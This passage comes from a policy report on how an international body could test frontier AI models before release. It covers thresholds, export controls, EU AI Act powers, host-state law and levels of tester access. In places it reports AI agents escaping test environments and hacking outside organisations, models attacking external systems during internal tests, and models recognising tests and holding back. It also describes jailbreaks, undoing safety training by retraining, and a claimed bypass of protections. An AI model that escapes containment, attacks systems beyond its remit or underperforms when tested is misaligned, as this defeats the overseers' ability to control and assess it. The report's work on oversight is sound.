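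Other proposals use the developer's revenue or spending. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover only companies that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). California's vetoed bill SB 1047 set a threshold of $100 million in training costs, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts. Financial thresholds spare start-ups and universities, which could not easily afford a long test, and can rely on company accounts that auditors already check. But they could miss a small firm that makes a downloaded model dangerous with a little extra training, or a state laboratory with no revenue.

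Intended use works well as a criterion for narrow products, such as software that sorts job applications, because everyone knows what they are for. It works badly for general-purpose models, since the skill that helps a bank find flaws in its own systems also helps a thief find them. Intended use is more helpful as a ground for exemption, such as for a model that only reads medical scans.

A sensible charter would combine these triggers. Developers would notify the institution before any training run above the computation threshold, and a quick capability test of the finished model would decide whether it needed a full test. The institution would also need the power to require testing of a model below the threshold if it showed signs of dangerous skills. Company size could determine the fee. For the cyber model, this would mean notice before training and a quick test well before the 30-day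 countdown began.

### Models that stay inside the company

A testing requirement tied to release does not cover models that a company keeps for its own use. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in August 2026 American officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing this late reduces the risk of certifying one version and selling another, as happened with the 737 MAX. However, employees may have used a cyber model for months before anyone outside the company examines it.

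A model can do harm during those months. Someone may steal the weights, or the model may attack outside systems, as models did during companies' internal tests in 2026. Barnett is also concerned about models that speed up AI research, because they could help produce far more dangerous successors. A company has strong commercial reasons to use such a model itself before selling it.

A charter can close much of this gap by requiring the quick test earlier, for example before employees outside the training team start using the model, or before it first works unsupervised with internet access. Companies would object that they produce many unfinished versions and cannot stop for each one. They could reasonably ask for a short automated test at this stage and a full examination only of the version they plan to release.

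### Changes to open-weight models

The developer of a closed model controls later changes to it and can report them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users of open-weight models can often undo refusal training easily, and that the developer cannot monitor or ban those users.

Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

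Testers should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do after a competent user has removed its refusals and trained it further. Testers can do some of that training themselves but cannot anticipate every later change, so the standard for publishing weights needs a wider safety margin than the standard for selling access to a closed model.

The institution could also treat a heavily altered model as a new one. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for training after the main run. Such a rule would cover a company that built a major product on someone else's weights, but not a criminal who spent a few hundred dollars removing a model's refusals.

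Axios reported that the American framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The company with the cyber model could therefore take the model outside the framework's scope by publishing its weights.

### Military systems

Most plans will probably need to exempt military and intelligence systems, as Trager and colleagues proposed, for the major powers to join. Barnett expects that states may refuse to let outsiders track the chips in sensitive military data centres or inspect classified research programmes. A state with no secret programme would then have trouble proving to its rivals that it has none.

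The exemption matters especially for cyber models, because armed forces and intelligence agencies want the skills that make these models dangerous. The NSA's director decides which American models are covered, but the agency also spies on foreign computer networks. Other governments would be unlikely to trust its judgment about a model it might want to use.

A charter can limit the damage by exempting particular uses instead of whole models. If the company sold the cyber model to both the army and the public, it would still have to submit the public version, and the institution would learn roughly what the army had bought. The institution still could not test a separate military model, but developing one in complete secrecy would be difficult. Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme.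 Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which would also make secrecy harder.

### Developers outside the agreement

Hassabis's plan would cover every frontier model "no matter their country of origin", but TechCentral notes that it does not explain how an American-backed body would make Chinese developers submit to testing. The American framework includes no attempt to do so. It depends on companies wanting to be on good terms with the US government, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

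How much this matters depends on how far behind the outsiders are. No exact measure exists, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open-weight models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. If China stays outside, the lag of open-weight models is therefore a fair proxy for the outsiders' lag.

Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (May 2026) that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. It also found that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

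AISI looked at cyber skills in July 2026 and put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. On a simulated network of about 20 machines, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. A full attack on that network takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours.

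In the joint test later that month, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months.

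These measurements have weaknesses. The newsletter Interconnects criticises comparisons that use simple standard set-ups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models with. AISI thinks its own method slightly underestimates open-weight models. It also warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber skill that two closed models made in April 2026. For planning, four to seven months is probably the best available estimate for cyber models, but it could change quickly.

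Suppose the United States joins a testing regime and China does not. The company finishes the cyber model in January, the test shows that it can take over a corporate network by itself, and the American regulator blocks the release. This only delays the danger, because a comparable model from outside the regime, possibly with open weights, appears in May if the lag is four months or in August if it is seven.

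The delay is still useful if people act during it. AISI describes the gap as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare. A bank in Barbados could repair its weakest systems between January and May, provided the institution promptly told its members what the model could do. If the report took six months to clear, attackers would already have a similar model by the time members received it. Blocking the release may also slow the developers who are trying to catch up. American officials accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, which is harder to do before those models are on sale.

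### The cost to those who comply

Critics object that partial coverage penalises the companies and countries that accept testing. A company in a member country would have to wait for its test results while a rival outside the regime could sell untested models. Some experts told Axios that even the voluntary American framework could give Chinese competitors an advantage, because it does not cover open models. Dario Amodei makes a similar point about slowing AI development. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states without being overtaken.

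Supporters can reply that a few developers build the most capable models. In AISI's cyber evaluations, the most capable models have always been closed. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. A testing regime that covered about five companies would therefore detect most new dangerous skills when they first appeared, even if it never tested the models that followed.

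Which side has the better case depends on the length of the delay. A 30-day test would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead, and less if the company was still preparing its launch during the test. A six-month pause would use up all of it. The objection is therefore weak against testing and much stronger against long delays that only members have to observe. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer, so a wider lead would not necessarily settle the matter.

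The reply also depends on US membership. If the United States stays outside, as seems likely for now, the concentration of capability becomes an argument against the regime, because the institution would mainly test models months behind the ones its members were worried about.

### Checking a draft charter

Certain phrases in a draft charter show that its coverage is narrower than it appears:

- If a test is due only "before release" or "before placing on the market", internal use is outside the rules.
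- If the computation line is in the treaty itself and only an amendment can change it, the line could be out of date before enough states ratify the amendment. A figure in an annex that a technical body can revise is safer.
- "State of the art" without a definition, as in the American framework, leaves somebody to decide case by case. The charter should say who.
- A general exemption for "national security" lets a state withdraw any model it likes, including one on sale to the public.
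- If developers "may" submit their models, the system is voluntary, however strict the tests are.

A reader can also test the draft charter on the ten most capable current models, including some with open weights and some from countries unlikely to join, by working out which event would trigger a test of each model and who would have to hand it over. The reader can then repeat the exercise as if two years had passed, with the same computation threshold but each model needing only a ninth of the computation. If most of the ten then fall below the threshold, the charter needs a faster way to revise it or a power to require tests of models below it.

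## Obtaining legal authority across borders

A rule about which models need testing does not bind a company until some state's law requires the company to follow it. Treaties bind the states that join them, not the companies inside those states. Normally, therefore, states agree a treaty, each legislature writes the treaty's duties into national law, and a national regulator applies that law by requiring companies to submit their models or face a penalty. If any of these steps is missing, the testers must rely on the company's consent.

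### From a treaty to a company

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can enter private plants in the United States on the authority of the treaty, a federal law and, if necessary, a warrant. The US Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to American companies until October 1998. That law makes it illegal to refuse an authorised inspection, and if a plant's owner withholds consent, the US government asks a judge for a warrant. The law also lets the President refuse an inspection that he thinks would threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending American samples to a laboratory abroad. A US law on AI testing would probably contain similar conditions, with a ban on sending model weights abroad in place of the ban on sending samples.

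A US president can sign some international agreements without the Senate's consent, but these agreements generally cannot give a regulator authority over companies when Congress has withheld it. Even a ratified treaty may have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement it, as the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008.

The European Union is the main exception to the chain. Its regulations bind companies directly in all 27 member states, and the European Commission can fine an American company without a national regulator's approval. This required the member states to give up some of their lawmaking power, a step that none of the calls of autumn 2026 includes.

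Consent can still be useful. The company with the cyber model could sign a contract promising testers 20 days of access to it, and a court could award damages if the company broke the promise. But no contract would let the company do something its own government had forbidden.

### What a host state can grant

An international body also needs an agreement with its host state, the country on whose territory it sits. Switzerland has hosted CERN under such an agreement since 1955, and a Swiss law of 2007 sets out what the government may offer to other organisations. The usual terms cover three things:

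- **Premises.** Swiss police may enter only with the consent of the organisation's head.
- **Archives.** No Swiss authority may search or seize the organisation's papers and data, wherever in Switzerland it keeps them.
- **Staff.** Nobody can sue or prosecute employees in Swiss courts for what they do as part of their job. The organisation can waive this immunity, and it does not cover private crimes.

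Host states usually add tax exemptions and easier entry for foreign staff. The protection of archives would matter most for a testing laboratory. A rival company could not get a Swiss court to order the release of the cyber model's test records, and the police could not seize a copy of the weights.

The agreement binds only Switzerland. It gives the laboratory no right to a model that a company holds in California, and it does not protect the company's employees from American prosecution if they send the model illegally. It also covers only what the laboratory holds. If testers in Geneva query the model on the company's own servers, American courts can still order the company to produce the records on those servers.

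A state can extend such protection to a foreign government's servers on its territory. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg treats a data centre holding Estonian government records much as it would treat an embassy. The United States could do the same for an international tester's records on American soil, but would have to agree to it separately.

### Executive Order 14409

The cyber model is in the United States, where no federal law requires a company to submit a model for testing. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order described earlier, only invites developers to do so. The order's 30 days run up to release to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the review may have to start before the company's own countdown. If the company wanted to give the model to a few banks on day 20 of its countdown, it would have to submit the model ten days before the countdown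 began to give the government the full 30 days.

The order provides for protecting the developer's secrets but not for passing test results to other governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways a risky model could escape review: the developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short.

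In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, act as outside assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

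The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, but officials can still use the powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The model was essentially Mythos 5 with added protections. Mythos 5 had strong cyber skills, and only selected organisations could use it. Another company then claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's protections. According to an official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, the administration asked Anthropic to pause the release, but Anthropic did not.

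On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm. Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

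Anthropic disputed the reason for the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received no written details of the government's concern and had seen only a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, and outsiders could not check either side's account.

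Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited two powers as its legal basis, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a worldwide licence requirement of this kind. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that authority.

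Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, and Anthropic negotiated. On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July, after about 18 days.

That same month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. The government had requested this but had not issued any such order. After what had happened to Anthropic, a company could reasonably doubt that it was safe to refuse.

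The order would have stopped most international testers. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's protections before its release, but its foreign staff could not have continued without a licence. Moving the work to the United States would not have helped, because the letter also covered foreigners there. An institution therefore needs standing permission before it receives its first model. American export rules contain exceptions for equipment sent to the IAEA for safeguards and to the international chemical weapons inspectorate for inspections. An AI testing body could ask for a similar exception.

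Companies have little warning of such letters. In November 2026 the department formally withdrew a published export control on model weights, which it had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The withdrawal removed a general rule that a tester could have planned around, but the department can still send letters to individual companies.

### Britain loses and regains access

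Britain's institute, AISI, tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official told Politico the reason was "Because they're American companies", and said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

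Britain's AISI has no statutory power to demand a model, so an informal request from Washington was enough to put its access in doubt. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, to which Britain had no legal claim, and declined to comment on the request. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI wrote in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model.

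By 12 October the White House had dropped the request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again test leading models before release and was already examining Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited weeks of talks with the US government and the developers. The announcement did not list every model, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* does not mention a handover of Mythos 5.1. According to NDTV Profit, when asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

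Britain got its access back in under three weeks because it has a close relationship with the US government and a well-funded institute that the companies value. Barbados has neither of these advantages. An international body with many members might have more influence than Barbados alone, but it would also include states that the White House trusts less than it trusts Britain.

### Should the home government decide who tests?

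American officials had a serious reason for going first. A model that finds software flaws will also find them in American government systems. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the June models locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their defences, which he thought might take a few weeks. A foreign institute that tested a model in the meantime would learn about some of those flaws, and its government might prefer to exploit them rather than report them.

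The other concern is proliferation, because every organisation that receives the weights is another target for thieves. A national government can vet its own testers and act within hours, as one did in June. An international committee would probably need longer than that just to meet.

But gatekeeping leaves other governments without evidence about a model that their citizens may soon use or that criminals may soon use against them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding foreign safety institutes, as the June order did, weakens the shared evidence that countries need in a crisis and does not make the United States better prepared. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the order withdrew it days later.

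*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, accepts that governments may have good reasons to examine models early, but objects that the American criteria are secret, so those left out can't challenge them. RUSI also expects exclusion to push countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese, or towards building their own. Either would reduce the influence the US gains from controlling access.

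The security argument is strong against sending the cyber model's weights to 20 governments, but much weaker against letting a few vetted specialists from an allied institute query the model on American servers while American officials watch. The length of the US government's head start also matters. A week would leave others about three weeks to test before release, but 30 days would leave them none.

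Independent testers might also have shortened the dispute in June. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Another institute could have checked this in a few days by running the same prompts.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU instead set out its powers in a statute, the AI Act. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

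Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a serious risk across the Union. The Commission can request access through the interface customers use or by deeper means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it can fine a company that breaks the rules or refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

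So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked outside organisations, both companies volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the requests that followed, which covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

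On 6 November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had been reporting incidents but that her staff had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Sources told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin before the end of the year or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information, so it had apparently neither fined the companies nor evaluated their models under Article 92.

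It is also unclear how far the Commission's powers reach before a model is released. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release. But Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official offered a compromise, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. The companies could challenge this interpretation in court.

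For the cyber model, the Commission could probably not force an evaluation during the 30 days. It might learn of the model earlier, because the Act requires companies to notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. From day 30 it could demand access and restrict sales in Europe. The company could avoid this by launching elsewhere first, though it would lose a large market.

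The Commission could also demand access to a model while the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign users. The company would then have to choose between a European fine and American penalties, which include prison for deliberate breaches of export law. It would almost certainly obey the Commerce Department. No company has yet faced this choice, because the June order ended a month before the Commission's powers began.

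### China's controls on technology and data

A testing body that included China would be subject to a second set of export controls. China's Export Control Law of 2020 requires licences for listed civilian items with military uses and for related technical data. It applies to Chinese citizens who provide such items to foreign organisations, so it could cover a Chinese scientist employed by an international laboratory.

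A separate Chinese catalogue lists technologies that need an export licence or cannot be exported at all. In August 2020 the government added several AI technologies to it, including speech recognition and software that recommends content to users. These controls have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of many powerful models, but they would matter more for closed models, unpublished attack methods and the data needed to test them.

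China's data laws also restrict what companies can share with foreign bodies. Companies must pass a security review by the Cyberspace Administration of China before sending abroad any "important data", a category that officials define sector by sector. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without approval. A body that only published test results would probably fall outside this ban, but one that imposed penalties might look more like a law-enforcement agency, and Chinese companies could then refuse to send it records.

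### A laboratory in Switzerland

Suppose 20 states set up a testing laboratory in Geneva and hire specialists from India and China. The American company is willing to let the laboratory test the cyber model before day 30. The table lists each required step, the law that governs it, and who could block it.

| Step | Law that governs it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The company agrees to a test | Contract law; no US statute requires the test | The company |
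| The company sends the weights, or lets Geneva query the model | US export law, if the Commerce Department requires a licence | The Commerce Department |
| The laboratory obtains advanced chips | US chip controls, which follow the chips abroad | The Commerce Department |
| The Indian and Chinese specialists move to Geneva | Host-state agreement and Swiss entry rules; home rules on travel and secrecy | Switzerland or the specialists' own governments |
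| The specialists use the model | US export law, applied by nationality | The Commerce Department |
| They bring test material from home | Indian or Chinese export and data law | The Indian or Chinese government |
| The laboratory stores the test records | Host-state agreement | No Swiss authority, unless the laboratory waives its immunity |
| The laboratory reports to its members | Its charter, its contract with the company, and US export law for technical details | The company or the Commerce Department |
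| The company puts the model on sale | US law, and EU law for sales in Europe | The US government, if it finds a legal power; the Commission in Europe |

Switzerland controls only the entry of staff and the protection of the site and its records. The Commerce Department could intervene at four of the nine steps, and arguably at the last one too.

Staff nationality matters because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. If a licence requirement covered the cyber model, showing it to a Chinese specialist in Geneva would require the same permission as sending it to China. American officials would probably refuse, partly because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to assist the country's intelligence services. They would be more likely to approve an Indian specialist. The laboratory could exclude its Chinese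 specialists from tests of American models, but then China would have less reason to believe the results.

Testing Chinese models in Geneva could require an American licence. Under the US chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the laboratory could need one if it provided a Chinese developer with more than a set amount of computing power, about that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule depends on where a data centre's corporate customers have their headquarters, so employing Chinese staff would not trigger it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the licence requirement can apply even to installed chips if their use changes.

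The laboratory would therefore need an agreement with the United States at least as much as one with Switzerland. The US agreement could name the categories of staff who may use American models, set the form of access, and grant a multi-year licence. The United States would insist on a right to suspend access in an emergency. The other members could ask it to give written reasons within a few days and to let the laboratory keep the records of any test already begun, so that the testers would not lose their findings.

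## Getting access to models that private companies hold

A law or an export licence can make it legal to test a company's cyber model, but in practice the company still decides how much the testers see. It holds the weights, runs the servers and knows how it trained the model. Two teams could both say they had tested the model, even if one had only sent it questions for a week and the other had retrained a copy and interviewed the engineers.

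### Six levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for deep access. It distinguishes black-box access, in which testers send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, in which testers can also study and alter the model's internal workings. A third category, outside-the-box access, covers information about the model, such as its training data, source code and the developer's own test results. Developers usually grant access in smaller steps than these three categories.

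| Access level | A question about the cyber model that lower levels cannot answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Will the version on sale help a customer break into a bank? |
| Queries with model protections switched off | What could the model do for someone who got past the protections? |
| The model's written reasoning | Did it fail an attack task for lack of skill, or did it recognise the test and hold back? |
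| Permission to retrain a copy | Could a little extra training restore a skill that the developer tried to remove? |
| The weights | Does its internal activity point to a weakness that no test prompt has triggered? |
| Staff-level presence | Did it attack outside systems during training, and did the company follow its own rules? |

Ordinary queries can reveal flaws but can't rule them out. If a model complies with three in every 10,000 dangerous requests, testers who send it 10,000 chosen at random still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failure (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Attackers choose their requests carefully, so they may succeed much more often than a random sample would suggest. Testers also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. This matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief won't have the filter.

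Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this text from customers. Testers read it for signs that the model has detected that it is being tested. The text is useful evidence but not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions often differ from the real causes.

Testers can retrain a model to find out how durable its protections are. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Testers can retrain the model through an interface on the company's servers, without holding a copy of it.

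With the weights, testers can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for prompts that defeat the model's protections. Such prompts often look like gibberish, so a person writing prompts by hand would be unlikely to find them. Testers can also examine the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues describe a model suspected of flattering users according to their politics. If nothing in its internal activity distinguished self-described conservatives from self-described liberals, that would be better evidence that it doesn't flatter them this way than any number of harmless answers. But methods for reading internal activity are still imperfect.

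Staff-level presence is both a deeper and a different kind of access. A team working in the company's office can learn about incidents during training that a tester with the weights may know nothing about, but the team may never see the weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluation company that wants this kind of work, but the problem's early origin supports the argument.

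There is also a case for modest access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats ordinary queries as the minimum for an informative audit. They show how the system behaves in practice, work for any type of model, and carry less risk than deeper access. For a closed model sold online, testers could probably answer the main questions about release with the first four levels. They would need the weights if those tests produced results they could not explain, and staff-level access to learn about the months before the countdown.

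Casper and colleagues want auditors to publish their level of access, because readers cannot interpret a result without it. A certificate could report the level as a standard grade. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one scheme with four "AI Assurance Levels", from the auditing institute AVERI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched AVERI in January 2026.

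### What testers get today

Besides the three developers that signed in May 2026, CAISI has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which date from 2024. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with CAISI and the British institute as voluntary. In 2025 OpenAI let the British institute attack its protections against biological misuse. It let the testers use model versions that did not refuse requests, and switched off some protections so that they could examine others separately.

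Private evaluators have published more about how long their access to models lasts. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has worked with several developers.

| Work in 2026 | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March | Each company's most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning |
| METR at Anthropic | One person for three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor and secure internal AI agents |
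| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Six days on site, over three visits | Records of the incident |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, with unedited reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |

The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents that the companies used internally. Time was a serious constraint in the Hugging Face investigation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An international team with 30 days would have to decide whether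 to do the same if the company handed over millions of pages and too few specialists were available.

Reviewers who rely on voluntary access can still criticize the company that grants it. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that its Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage (METR 2026). In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI doing AI research in another Anthropic risk report, and publicly concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusions. It objected, for instance, to the small sample in a survey of how people used the model. Anthropic continued to work with METR, but a company that disliked such a review could choose a different reviewer next time.

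### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes people familiar with the private talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

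Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received offices, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's detailed internal design. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined kinds of redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic's newer evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic report, needs approval to publish.

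Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four research labs as assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its terms fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides every request for further access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. But a safety committee of the OpenAI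 Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce receives computing power, equipment and desks but no other payment.

Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Under another condition, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI answers that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships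 over time.

By 4 December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The pilots may still produce important findings, but less than three months after Altman's promise, the assessors had no way to make him keep it. An international institution that relied on similar promises would have the same problem.

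### Five reasons to refuse, and what can be done about them

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and AI companies, with no uniform rules on access. Each evaluator has to negotiate its own access, and companies give several reasons for limiting it.

The first is theft of the weights. Testers can reduce this risk by leaving the weights on the company's servers and sending programs to run there. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which testers develop their programs on a mock model before the company runs them on the real one. Some results of a model's internal calculations would still let a tester reconstruct the weights, so the company needs a right to object to particular requests, and somebody neutral has to rule on the objections quickly. The company's own servers may not be very safe. EconoTimes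 carried the headline of a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems were highly vulnerable to state hackers.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from the test. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though the company says it will try to share details when there is a strong enough reason. Redaction works when a secret has little to do with the risk. But if the cyber model learned to attack networks because of an unusual training method, the method is both a valuable secret and the explanation other governments need. Testers could give the full report to a few officials and publish a shorter one. A company would accept this more readily if the officials came from one government rather than 20.

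Companies also fear that testing will delay a release. To limit the delay, testers can prepare on an earlier version of the model and agree to finish by a fixed date. But the final version may behave differently, and a company can use up the test period by giving testers broken accounts or answering them slowly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI listed for assessors in September include time to fix problems before findings are published. That is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, provided the agreement sets a time limit. Otherwise, the company could sell the model for months before customers learned of the flaw.

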